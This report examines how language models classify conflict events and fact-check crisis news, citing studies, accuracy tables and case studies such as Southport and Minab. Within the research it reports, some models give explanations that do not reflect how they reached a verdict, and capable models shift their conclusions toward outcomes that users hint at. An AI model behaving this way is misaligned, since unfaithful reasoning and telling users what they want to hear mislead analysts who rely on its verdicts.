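*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how models sort conflict reports. The test used records from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a project that catalogues political violence. Each record includes a short written description of an event. The models had to sort 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into six categories: violence against civilians, battles, explosions, protests, riots, and strategic developments, which include arrests and peace agreements.

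Muki and Owolabi tested four small general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. They also trained two models, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on 81,104 ACLED records from Africa. The last two columns of the table cover Cameroon, where the sample contained 339 battles and 362 attacks on civilians.

| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Accuracy, Cameroon | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles |
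|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | 69.9% | 16 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% | 68.8% | 35 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0% | 66.2% | 14 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | 61.8% | 62 | 0 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | 94.3% | 2 | 1 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | 96.4% | 1 | 3 |

Gemma labelled 18% of the battles in Cameroon as attacks on civilians, but never labelled an attack on civilians as a battle. A firefight between soldiers and separatists would therefore enter the database as an atrocity. An aid agency might send help to the wrong place, and a government accused of a massacre could point to the error to discredit accurate accusations. Gemma's mistake is still arguably safer than the reverse, which would hide a real massacre, if someone checks every reported attack. Mislabelled battles made up only a minority of Gemma's 382 errors in Cameroon. Across the models, a common mistake there was to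 label a strategic development as violence against civilians.

The two adapted models did far better, which suggests that an organisation with a large archive of checked reports can train a small model to sort new ones well. Their advantage may be smaller on reports in a very different style, such as a frightened resident's voice message, because they were trained on thousands of descriptions in ACLED's style and tested on more of the same.

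All the models also had an easier task than real triage because people had already checked and summarised the events. None of them had to decide whether an attack had happened, so even 97% accuracy is no evidence that a model can tell a true report from a false one.

Muki and Owolabi tested small and medium-sized models rather than frontier models, the most capable ones available, because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. The error rates therefore don't apply to current products such as ChatGPT or Claude. Small models still matter in this field because an organisation can run one on its own computers without sending a witness's testimony to a technology company.

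### Do models treat soldiers and rebels alike?

All six models applied the label "violence against civilians" less often to events involving state forces, such as the army or police, than to events involving other armed groups. In Nigeria, the gap was 36 percentage points for Llama and about 31 for each of the adapted models. Muki and Owolabi interpret these gaps as bias in favour of the state.

That goes too far, because the measure does not take account of what the two sides actually did. If rebels attacked civilians more often in the sample, a perfect model would show a gap too. AfroConfliBERT's results make this clear. It got 28 of the 1,000 Nigerian events wrong, and each side accounted for 500 events. Even if every error had widened the gap, the errors could explain only 5.6 points of it:

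28 ÷ 500 = 0.056

The other 25 points must come from ACLED's own labels. Those labels could understate violence by the state, for example if witnesses are afraid to report soldiers, but comparing the models with ACLED could not reveal that problem in the data.

The comparison is fairer when limited to events that ACLED recorded as attacks on civilians. In Nigeria, Mistral recognised 22.5 percentage points fewer of the attacks by state forces than of those by other groups, and OLMo recognised 12.5 points fewer. Llama recognised both equally well, but it wrongly applied the "attack on civilians" label to non-state groups more often than to state forces, by 17.7 points. These are real biases, and an analyst who used Mistral to decide what to read first would be more likely to miss an attack by state forces than one by another group.

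Some models were biased in a different direction in Cameroon. OLMo was 8.9 points better there at recognising attacks by state forces, and AfroConfliBERT was more likely to accuse state forces wrongly. An organisation therefore can't correct for the bias with the same adjustment in every country, and a model that passes a check in one country may fail it in another.

### When a phrase changes the category

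Muki and Owolabi also inserted or replaced words in the descriptions and counted how often the models changed their verdicts. In Nigeria, adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of verdicts, and adding "using excessive force" changed 19.3%. Neutral edits changed 4.4%. The same two phrases had no clear effect in Cameroon, where neutral edits alone changed 12.2% of verdicts.

In Cameroon, adding "violating human rights" changed four of six verdicts (66.7%). This is the study's most striking figure but also its weakest, because with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 96%.

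Some of these changes are also reasonable, because an "unprovoked" shooting is less likely to be part of a battle. "Brutally" carries much less information about what happened, yet it changed 26.2% of verdicts in Cameroon. In a war, each side's press office chooses such words deliberately. If both describe the same clash, a model that responds to tone may classify one version as a battle and the other as a massacre.

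Attribution may have a similar effect. This is more worrying because careful analysts add attribution on purpose. When the researchers added phrases such as "Government officials stated that", OLMo changed 36.7% of its verdicts for Cameroon. The test was too small to show that OLMo changed its verdicts more often after these edits than after neutral ones. Llama changed its verdict after four of 15 neutral edits, so some of the instability is not caused by loaded language.

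None of the eight kinds of edit changed any of AfroConfliBERT's verdicts in Cameroon, and the highest rate of changed verdicts in Nigeria was only 7.9%.

Users often try to correct a model by putting a few worked examples in their instructions, but the results in Cameroon were erratic. With five examples, Llama no longer mistook battles for attacks on civilians at a higher rate than the reverse. For OLMo, the difference between the two error rates grew from 2.5 percentage points with no examples to 10.4 with five. For Gemma, it fell from 18.3 points to 4.0 with three examples, then rose to 8.1 with five.

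A model's explanation is not a reliable warning sign either. When an edit changed the wording, Llama changed its stated reasons in 97.7% of cases and Gemma in 94.4%. Muki and Owolabi concluded that models often gave reasons for a changed verdict that did not reflect how they had reached it. An analyst who asked why a model had moved an event from one category to another would probably get a plausible answer, even if it was not the real reason.

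### Records that arrive after the decision

Muki and Owolabi could grade the models because ACLED had already classified the event in each description. They describe ACLED as close to real time, but its records go through several stages of verification. Someone sorting messages on the night of an attack has no finished record to compare with a model's label.

The events in the study date from 2020 to 2024, so the models' training data may also have included news about many of them. A test on new events would have to collect the models' labels first and score them once the reference data became available. An organisation that monitored its own model this way would learn about errors only after staff had acted on them.

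The records are also incomplete. Muki and Owolabi cite earlier research that found geographic biases in how events reach such databases. If an attack on a remote village never enters ACLED, a model that dismissed the first message about it will not be penalized.

### When the question points to an answer

Capable models may be easier to lead towards a conclusion than weaker ones. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 frontier models data on medical prices before and after a hospital merger. They had invented the data, so they knew the true effect. The merger affected 18 of the 50 hospitals. The standard method is to compare the price change at the affected hospitals with the change at the others. For example, if prices rose by 8% at the affected hospitals and 5% at the others, the merger would account for about three percentage points.

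The researchers designed the data so that the effect took time to appear and differed between subgroups, which left an analyst some choices. They then compared the models' conclusions under neutral instructions with their conclusions when the instructions hinted at a desired outcome. The hints added no evidence, so a reliable analyst would have ignored them. The models that were most often right under neutral instructions were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most in response to the hints.

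Allen and Peterson suggest two reasons. A more capable model can see more defensible ways to analyse the same data, so it has more ways to reach the desired result. It may also be better at working out what the user hopes to hear, and its training may have rewarded it for saying that. They had also considered that a capable model would recognise a hint as irrelevant, but their results mostly contradicted this.

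Hospital prices are very different from intelligence work, and 14 models are too few to establish a general rule about capability. But the mechanism would matter a great deal in triage. "What is this ship carrying?" and "Which of these items could belong to a nuclear weapons programme?" are questions about the same manifest, but the second hints that there is something to find. It is unclear how the Special Operations Command analyst worded the question. During a war, the hint could also come from earlier messages in the conversation or from a document that describes the ship as suspicious.

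People have a similar weakness. Allen and Peterson describe a study in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same dataset to answer the same question. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of the outcome to almost three times the odds. Their disagreement showed that the answer was uncertain, whereas an analyst who asks one chatbot once gets a single answer and no sign that a different wording would have changed it. Defense One describes Princeton research which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence and reinforces their existing biases.

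### The case for using models anyway

Much of the material that intelligence agencies collect is in languages that few of their staff know. Fortune (2024) reported that Rhombus Power, a company that sells predictions to governments, drew on more than 5,000 streams of data in 250 languages. No team of analysts could follow that much material, so most of it would go unread without software. Sorting reports with an imperfect model can still be much better than reading them in the order they arrive.

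Some uses carry much less risk than the one in the ship case, where the chatbot supplied the conclusion. Before the current generation of chatbots, the CIA used software to translate material and to alert analysts outside working hours to potentially important developments. Linda Weissgold, a former deputy director for analysis at the agency, told Fortune that the alerts could not include what had happened, because that was classified, so analysts learned only that there was something to come in and look at. A false alarm meant an unnecessary trip to the office, and the analyst still had to read the original report before anyone drew a conclusion.

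Some evidence also suggests that models can sort text at least as well as people. Muki and Owolabi cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT was 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at labelling political texts, at a lower cost, and another in which GPT-4 outperformed experts at identifying political affiliation. Both models are now old, and newer ones are probably better. These studies, like the tests of the two adapted models, measured how well software assigns labels, but did not test whether analysts who use it make better or faster decisions.

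Military officials also argue that a rival with faster analysis could keep an advantage. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force, including a programme to turn intelligence into military capabilities more quickly. Adversaries are already trying to do the same. Schuler reports that, according to Anthropic, someone linked to Iran used Claude to help build a system that tracked US naval positions from public information.

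The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require its systems to be traceable and reliable and its personnel to exercise appropriate judgement. But CNN reported that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-produced information. An analyst may therefore have to check a chatbot's answer against the original documents in one command but not in another.

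The war with Iran showed how little time faster processing can leave for checking. Military Times, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that targeting software generated hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours and enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets. That is about one every 86 seconds. A half-hour check of each target would have taken 500 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. A large military could check targets at that pace, but it had to plan for the staff before the war began.

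The girls' school in Minab was hit on the first day. Many people suspected AI, but Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. Sources briefed on preliminary findings had told CNN that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school, according to Military Times. On that account, the false information was already in the intelligence before any model could have processed it, and faster software would only have delivered it sooner.

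## What does each kind of error cost in a crisis?

Believing a false report can cause visible harm, such as a riot or a strike on the wrong building. The harm from dismissing a true report is often harder to see, because nobody records help that wasn't sent. Which error is worse depends on the decision that follows, so the same evidence can justify evacuating a town but not bombing it. Experiments find that people often follow a chatbot's verdict even when it is wrong, so users can pick up both kinds of error from the model.

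### Accept, reject or hold

Someone who receives an unconfirmed report can accept it, reject it, or hold it until more evidence arrives. Let p be the probability that the report is true, a the cost of accepting a false report, r the cost of rejecting a true one, and w the cost of waiting. The expected cost of each choice, meaning its average over many similar cases, is:

- Accept: (1 − p) × a
- Reject: p × r
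- Hold: w

Suppose an editor has to decide whether to publish a rumour that a shell hit the hospital in Velm, with a = 10, r = 5 and w = 1. (Only the ratios between these numbers matter.) If the probability p that the rumour is true is 50%, the expected harm is 5 from publishing it, 2.5 from rejecting it and 1 from holding it. Holding does less expected harm than rejecting when p is above 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, and less than publishing when p is below 1 − 1 ÷ 10, or 0.9. The editor should therefore reject the rumour if p is below 20%, publish it if p is above 90%, and hold it in between.

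If w is more than ar ÷ (a + r), which is about 3.3 here, holding is never the best choice, whatever the value of p. Publishing is then better than rejecting when p is above a ÷ (a + r), or 67%.

Different decisions have very different costs. The numbers below are also invented.

| Decision | a | r | w | Reject | Hold | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a rumour | 10 | 5 | 1 | Below 20% | 20% to 90% | Above 90% |
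| Evacuate a town | 2 | 100 | 5 | Below 2% | Never | Above 2% |
| Strike a building | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | Below 10% | 10% to 99.8% | Above 99.8% |

A needless evacuation is expensive, but ignoring a real warning can kill hundreds of people. If the warning has a 10% chance of being true, the expected loss is 1.8 for leaving, 5 for waiting and 10 for staying. In the military strike example, an officer who is 95% sure that a building is an enemy headquarters should still wait, because the expected loss is 50 for striking and 2 for waiting. Even if the target were about to move and the expected loss from waiting were 25, the officer would need to be 98% sure before striking.

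The calculation assumes that waiting brings an answer, but the editor may wait an hour, incur the harm w, and know no more than before. It also leaves out that the harm from waiting tends to grow with time and, for an evacuation, occurs almost entirely when the warning is true.

Even so, the calculation shows why a bare "true" or "false" from a chatbot is a poor basis for action. The verdict depends on a threshold, but the chatbot rarely has information about what the user will do with the answer. A parent in Velm deciding whether to leave tonight and an editor deciding what to publish need different thresholds for the same rumour.

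### When half the "fake" verdicts are wrong

The value of a verdict also depends on the base rate, here the share of images that are fake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images from a war are fake, and a checker is right 90% of the time on both real and fake images.

| | Checker answers "fake" | Checker answers "real" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fake images | 90 | 10 |
| 900 real images | 90 | 810 |

Half of the 180 images labeled "fake" are real. The "real" labels are much more reliable, with 810 of 820 correct, or almost 99%.

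The editor's costs suggest accepting images the checker calls "real" and holding those it calls "fake". After a "real" verdict, the probability that the image is authentic is above the 90% needed to accept it. After a "fake" verdict, it is 50%, which is in the range for holding. Accepting all 1,000 images would cost 1,000. Accepting the "real" ones and rejecting the "fake" ones would cost 550, and holding the "fake" ones instead would cost 280.

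The same checker's "fake" verdicts are less reliable when fewer of the images are fake. If half the images were fake, 90% of those verdicts would be right. If only 10 in 1,000 were fake, as might happen when a platform scans every upload, 92% of the verdicts would be wrong. A detector that works well on pictures people already doubt may therefore work badly on every upload.

The share of crisis images that are authentic is mostly unknown. Grok gave roughly as many "true" verdicts as "false" ones on the posts that users questioned. That balance seems reasonable, since Wack and Warren rechecked a sample with a Perplexity model, which agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones. But only 5% of the questions were about whether an image or video was authentic, so the balance is of little use for estimating how many war photographs are authentic.

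### The false name after the Southport attack

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a Taylor Swift-themed dance event in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people on X were sharing a false name for the attacker and describing him as a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. *From rumours to riots* (2024), an analysis by the extremism research group ISD, traced the name to a post that also said the attacker was on an "MI6 watch list". MI5 handles domestic terrorism, so this detail suggested that the poster had no inside information. A website called Channel3 Now then published the name in an article, which accounts with large followings cited as news.

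The police did not confirm that the name was false until around midday the next day. By 3 p.m., more than 18,000 accounts on X had mentioned the name over 30,000 times. That evening, rioters took over a vigil for the victims, attacked the local mosque and reportedly injured more than 50 police officers. About nine hours after the police denial, TikTok was still suggesting a search for the supposed attacker's arrest.

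The BBC's *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots* reports that the violence spread to other towns, where rioters attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. Police made over 1,500 arrests and needed an estimated 40,000 extra officer shifts in ten days, according to a parliamentary report cited in About Manchester's *Parliament committee finds no evidence of two tier policing*.

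The false name was only part of the cause. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by British MPs, concluded that misleading and hateful messages drove the violence "in part". GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a post that called the attacker a Muslim immigrant and got 6.8 million views. The same user's reply, which included the false name, got 1.4 million. Many people therefore saw the broader falsehood without the name, and correcting only the name would not have corrected what they had read.

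Waiting did serious harm, but the police had legal reasons for it. The law banned publication of a suspect's name if he was under 18, and contempt-of-court rules, which protect a fair trial, limited what else they could release. Another committee of MPs found that the lack of information "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". The Independent reported that the police eventually denied the false name without giving the real one. An earlier denial might have slowed the rumour at little risk to the trial.

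No evidence shows that a language model invented or checked the name. Channel3 Now may have used AI to write news, according to *Guardian* reporting cited by GNET. ABC News' *Online misinformation is fueling tensions over the Southport stabbing attack* found possibly AI-generated stories on the site, along with an apology that came after the name had spread widely. The case mainly shows the harm that can follow when people accept a false report. A chatbot that searched the web on the first evening could have found the name in what looked like a news article and found no police denial.

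### A fake explosion at the Pentagon

On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside what looked like the Pentagon spread on Twitter (now X). One account that shared it imitated Bloomberg News and had a paid verification tick. US share prices dipped by a fraction of a percent and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department posted that there had been no explosion.

The picture probably came from an image generator, but no language model is known to have classified it as real. The harm was small because the claim was easy to check. Thousands of people work in the Pentagon, and the fire department could deny the story without the legal limits the police faced after Southport. A similar picture of a remote army base might have moved markets for hours.

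### When people dismiss true reports

In August 1942, Gerhart Riegner of the World Jewish Congress sent a telegram from Geneva reporting a Nazi plan to murder the Jews of Europe, which he said he could not confirm. US State Department officials doubted the report and did not pass it to its intended recipient, the American Jewish leader Rabbi Stephen Wise. Wise received it through London, but the department asked him not to publicise it until officials had investigated. They confirmed it in November, and the killing had continued in the meantime. Believing the report sooner might not have saved many people in German-held territory, but it would have given governments three more months to respond.

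Ignored warnings of natural disasters show the harm more directly. In October 1985, geologists in Colombia published a map showing that mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz could reach the town of Armero. Nobody had evacuated the town when the volcano erupted on the night of 13 November. About two and a half hours later, mudflows killed more than 20,000 people there. The volcanologist Barry Voight concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. In the terms used above, they gave too much weight to a and too little to r.

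Language models had no part in either case. They did contribute to some of the recent errors:

| Case | Error | Role of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Southport name, 2024 | False acceptance | May have written other articles on a site that spread the name |
| Pentagon picture, 2023 | False acceptance | None known |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | False acceptance | A chatbot misidentified the cargo |
| Riegner telegram, 1942 | False rejection | None |
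| Armero, 1985 | False rejection | None |
| Capture of Nicolás Maduro, 2026 | False rejection | ChatGPT and Perplexity denied it |
| Minab school, 2026 | False rejection | Grok denied the strike, and people also dismissed photographs without a model's help |

No case involving a language model is known to have caused a death. The Chinese ship case came closest, but officials called off the boarding. The chatbots' denials misled users and led some people to accuse news organisations of faking evidence. Worse harm from a false rejection would be hard to detect, though, because someone who stayed at home after a chatbot dismissed a warning might die without telling anyone why they stayed.

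People may already lean towards disbelieving true news. Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 67 experimental articles that found people were worse at recognising true news than false news. They also cite survey experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy training lowered belief in false information, but made factual information seem less credible too.

### The liar's dividend

People who commit abuses can benefit from fakes they didn't make. Once people know that software can generate a convincing photograph, a government can call an authentic one AI-generated and expect some people to believe it. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

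A wrongdoer can delay the publication of authentic evidence by raising doubts about it, without persuading anyone that it is fake. Given the harm the editor assigns to each kind of error, a photograph with a 95% chance of being authentic should be published. If accusations of fakery lower the editor's estimate to 80%, waiting becomes the best choice, and the story may come out too late to matter.

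When more fakes circulate, genuine images also become harder to trust, even if the checkers get no worse. In the example of 1,000 images, almost 99% of "real" verdicts are right when 100 images are fake. When 500 are fake, 90% are right, which is no longer above the editor's threshold for publishing.

The war in Iran produced both fake images and accusations of fakery, as with the photographs from Minab. So far, the resulting doubt has mainly delayed human rights investigators. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that her team had received an unprecedented number of requests to examine images for signs of AI. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch said deepfakes had not changed how his investigators work, but that the doubt and noise around them slowed the work down.

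In experiments, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed over 15,000 Americans real stories about politicians' scandals, followed by invented denials. Calling a story misinformation raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but was largely ineffective against video. They ran the experiments before convincing generated video was common, so video may offer less protection now.

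A chatbot that wrongly calls a real picture fake or old can increase the liar's dividend, because the accused party can cite its answer as a seemingly neutral check. Social media users cited Grok's replies about the Minab school in this way.

### Do people believe a model's verdict?

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested this with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 or people. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but only three of the 20 true ones. It labelled four true headlines false, and its answers on the other 13 were uncertain.

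When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, the share of participants who believed it fell by 12.75 percentage points. When its answer about a false headline was uncertain, belief in the headline rose by 9.12 points. The second result comes from only two headlines, so it may not hold for others.

Overall, ChatGPT's checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in true ones. The human checks could confirm true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely did, so they may have helped more because they were more accurate than because people preferred human advice.

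*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem with claims drawn from Wikipedia. People who read a ChatGPT explanation judged 74% of the claims correctly, compared with 59% for people who had no help. When the explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35%, while unaided people scored 49% on the same claims. People who read Wikipedia passages instead did about as well overall, at 73%, and were less easily misled. But they took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one, which is a disadvantage in a crisis.

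Newer models give better verdicts, but their mistakes still persuade people. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two studies in which 705 Americans checked political headlines with GPT-5.1 chatbots that could search the web. The chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after the conversation.

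| Headline | Verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Wrongly labelling a true headline false changed participants' trust in it two to four times as much as wrongly labelling a false headline true. One likely reason is that participants trusted true headlines more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. For someone sharing an authentic picture of an attack, this means a chatbot that wrongly rejects the picture can reduce trust in it by about as much as a correct confirmation would have increased it.

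The chatbots' "unverifiable" answers also changed what people believed. Trust in false headlines fell in both studies, while trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 in one and rose by 0.19 in the other. Some users may have taken "unverifiable" to mean "probably false", so a chatbot that withholds judgment on a report can still make users less likely to believe it.

He and colleagues set up some chatbots to lean left and others right, but the slant made little difference. Other work has found larger effects. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a model is less persuasive when people think it is biased. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. During a war, people may likewise discount a chatbot they associate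 with the other side.

### Learning when to trust a chatbot

People could in principle learn which chatbots to trust by seeing how often they are right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 reasoning questions, then had them discuss five with an adviser. Some advisers were models that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong models persuaded them 21% of the time and the accurate ones 67%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong models persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate ones 38%.

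Users checking breaking news are much like the participants without feedback. They may not learn for weeks whether a strike happened as the chatbot described, and by then they may have forgotten what it said. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in some ways, because the models were told to argue for a wrong answer and most people found the puzzles hard. In a separate experiment with feedback, participants followed model advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

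But people also reject some correct answers. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an AI that was always correct raised participants' accuracy on fact-checks from 63.3% to 80.0%, so they still got a fifth wrong after seeing the right answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people were more likely to reject a correct answer if they thought the question was difficult for the chatbot. Sensible users would expect chatbots to struggle with breaking news, so some will dismiss accurate answers about real attacks.

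Access to the underlying evidence changes how people judge a verdict. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people could open the documents behind an AI verdict without leaving the page. They overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source of information, although they used them less when the AI also explained its verdict. In an earlier study the paper cites, the evidence was behind links, and participants opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time.

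### One error repeated to many people

Suppose 1,000 people ask about the Velm hospital rumour. If each asks a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 people will be misled. If all 1,000 ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that everyone is. The average number of people misled is 100 in both cases.

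The shared error does more harm when damage grows faster than the number of people misled. One person with a false belief about Southport could do little, but a crowd could attack a mosque. If harm rose with the square of the number misled, the single model would cause about ten times as much on average:

0.10 × 1,000² = 100,000, compared with roughly 100² = 10,000

A shared error is also harder to notice, because a friend who checks a wrong answer with the same model might get that answer too. If people relied on independent advisers instead, most of those around someone who was misled would have heard the truth.

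*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that hospitals, emergency services and infrastructure operators may buy the same system and share its weaknesses, so they could all fail at once. It also warns that financial firms could cause a sudden market crash if their systems misread the same input in the same way. The fake Pentagon picture is the kind of input that could cause such a crash.

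But human errors are often shared too. The thousands of accounts that repeated the false Southport name were mostly copying each other, and major newsrooms relied on the same statement about the al-Ahli hospital. Chatbots also don't always give everyone the same answer. A study by He and colleagues found highly consistent verdicts on headlines up to six months old, but Grok contradicted itself about the AI-generated airport video. That inconsistency probably limited how many people each wrong answer misled, but it also meant that people couldn't rely on Grok when it was right.

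A single model is easier to correct than thousands of people, since one fact-check or software update can change every later answer. But the correction doesn't reach people who asked earlier unless the company contacts them or they ask again. If the rumour was about where shells are falling, they may already have acted on the wrong answer.

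## Which safeguards reduce these errors?

Giving a model relevant fact-checks raises its accuracy more than any other safeguard researchers have measured, but nobody has written a fact-check in the first hours of an event. Search, abstention, signed photographs and human review can still help then, though each has gaps. How often a model abstains depends heavily on the product. In tests from October and November 2026, four leading models guessed between 4% and 59% of the time when they lacked the right answer.

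### Supplying the model with fact-checks

Curated evidence is material that people have selected and checked before a model sees it. In November 2025, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested how much such evidence helps in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They built a database of 24,451 summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. For each claim, a program found the summaries closest to it in meaning and gave them to the model. The model then had to place the claim on PolitiFact's six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "Not enough information".

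The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims. Models given fact-checks received six summaries per claim. The scores below are macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Neither | Web search | Fact-checks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

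Giving the models PolitiFact fact-checks raised their scores by an average of 233% across all the settings tested. Without fact-checks, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored only about 0.06 higher than standard models. Web search helped GPT-4o greatly, probably in part because it often found the same fact-checks. GPT-4o linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link of any kind in only 14 of 6,137 answers. GPT-4o mini did worse with both web search and fact-checks than with fact-checks alone, so adding web search to good evidence can reduce accuracy.

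These scores exaggerate how well the models weigh evidence, because every summary included PolitiFact's verdict. A model could score well by finding the right summary and copying its label. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, still scored only 0.38 with six summaries.

DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, and they warn that models may do worse on new claims. In their test, the program that retrieved fact-checks for the models missed the matching one for only about 3% of claims. On the night of a shelling, it would fail for every claim about the attack, because no fact-check would exist yet. When the program missed the matching fact-check, the models often gave a verdict anyway, although they had been told to answer "Not enough information" if the retrieved summaries were irrelevant.

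Some evidence can be curated before an attack. An archive of old war photographs would contain the 2023 bakery fire, so a chatbot could reject the claim "Velm tonight" within minutes of the post. The archive could not confirm the resident's new photograph, and a chatbot might wrongly conclude that the photograph was fake because it was not in the archive.

### Compulsory search with dated sources

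Companies do not disclose how their software determines whether a question needs a web search, according to CJR. They could instead make the chatbot search for every question about current affairs and show the date of each source. This would probably have prevented ChatGPT from denying that Nicolás Maduro had been captured. In the test on same-day BBC stories, the models' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points when search was turned off.

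A rule for when a model should search is harder to write than it sounds, because an ordinary factual question can become a question about breaking news, as "Who is the president of Venezuela?" did on 3 January. Searching every time would solve this, but it takes longer and costs more.

Dated sources protect against old articles much better than against old pictures, because an event, a picture and a post can each have a different date. The article about the 2023 fire has a 2023 date, so a chatbot that compared dates would rule it out as a report of tonight's shelling. But when somebody reposts the 2023 picture, the new post has tonight's date.

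A chatbot required to search for a new event may find nothing, or ten copies of one rumour. Earlier tests found that search also makes models less willing to abstain, so the chatbot needs a rule for what to say when it finds nothing. "I searched at 21:10 and found no report from Velm after 20:00" would be accurate and useful, whereas "That didn't happen" would deny the event only because the search found no reports. Tests so far have compared models with and without search, but have not shown how much the timestamps themselves help readers.

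### Getting models to admit that they don't know

Most tests of knowledge give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model loses nothing by guessing on such a test, so companies have a reason to train models that attempt every question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test with a different incentive. It asked 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics and gave one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. The company also reports how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, which it calls the hallucination rate:

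wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports this rate as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, respectively.

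A low rate has a price. This table converts the published October scores into approximate results for 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 45 | 375 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 20 | 500 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon scores highest, with 580 − 45 = 535 points. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, Argon leads with 280 points, Carbon has 130, and Claude falls to −1,100. Argon overtakes Carbon when a wrong answer does about four times as much harm. A company that sells one chatbot for both pub quizzes and war news has to choose one weight for wrong answers across both uses, or train the chatbot to tell them apart.

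A low guess rate is only impressive in a model that also answers many questions correctly. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a guess rate of zero and be useless. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, lists a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, as having the third-lowest rate, at 8%. In November 2025, a program that always declined would have scored more points than all but three of the models, because the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones.

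The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, it rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Settings also matter. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses only 4% of the time at medium reasoning effort. A user who learned to trust one version's "I don't know" might have to reassess that trust after an update.

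All of these figures measure stored knowledge on questions with settled answers. On breaking news, a model has to judge whether the reports it has just found are good enough. The claims with no matching fact-check in DeVerna and colleagues' study are closer to breaking news, and the models often failed to abstain on them. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

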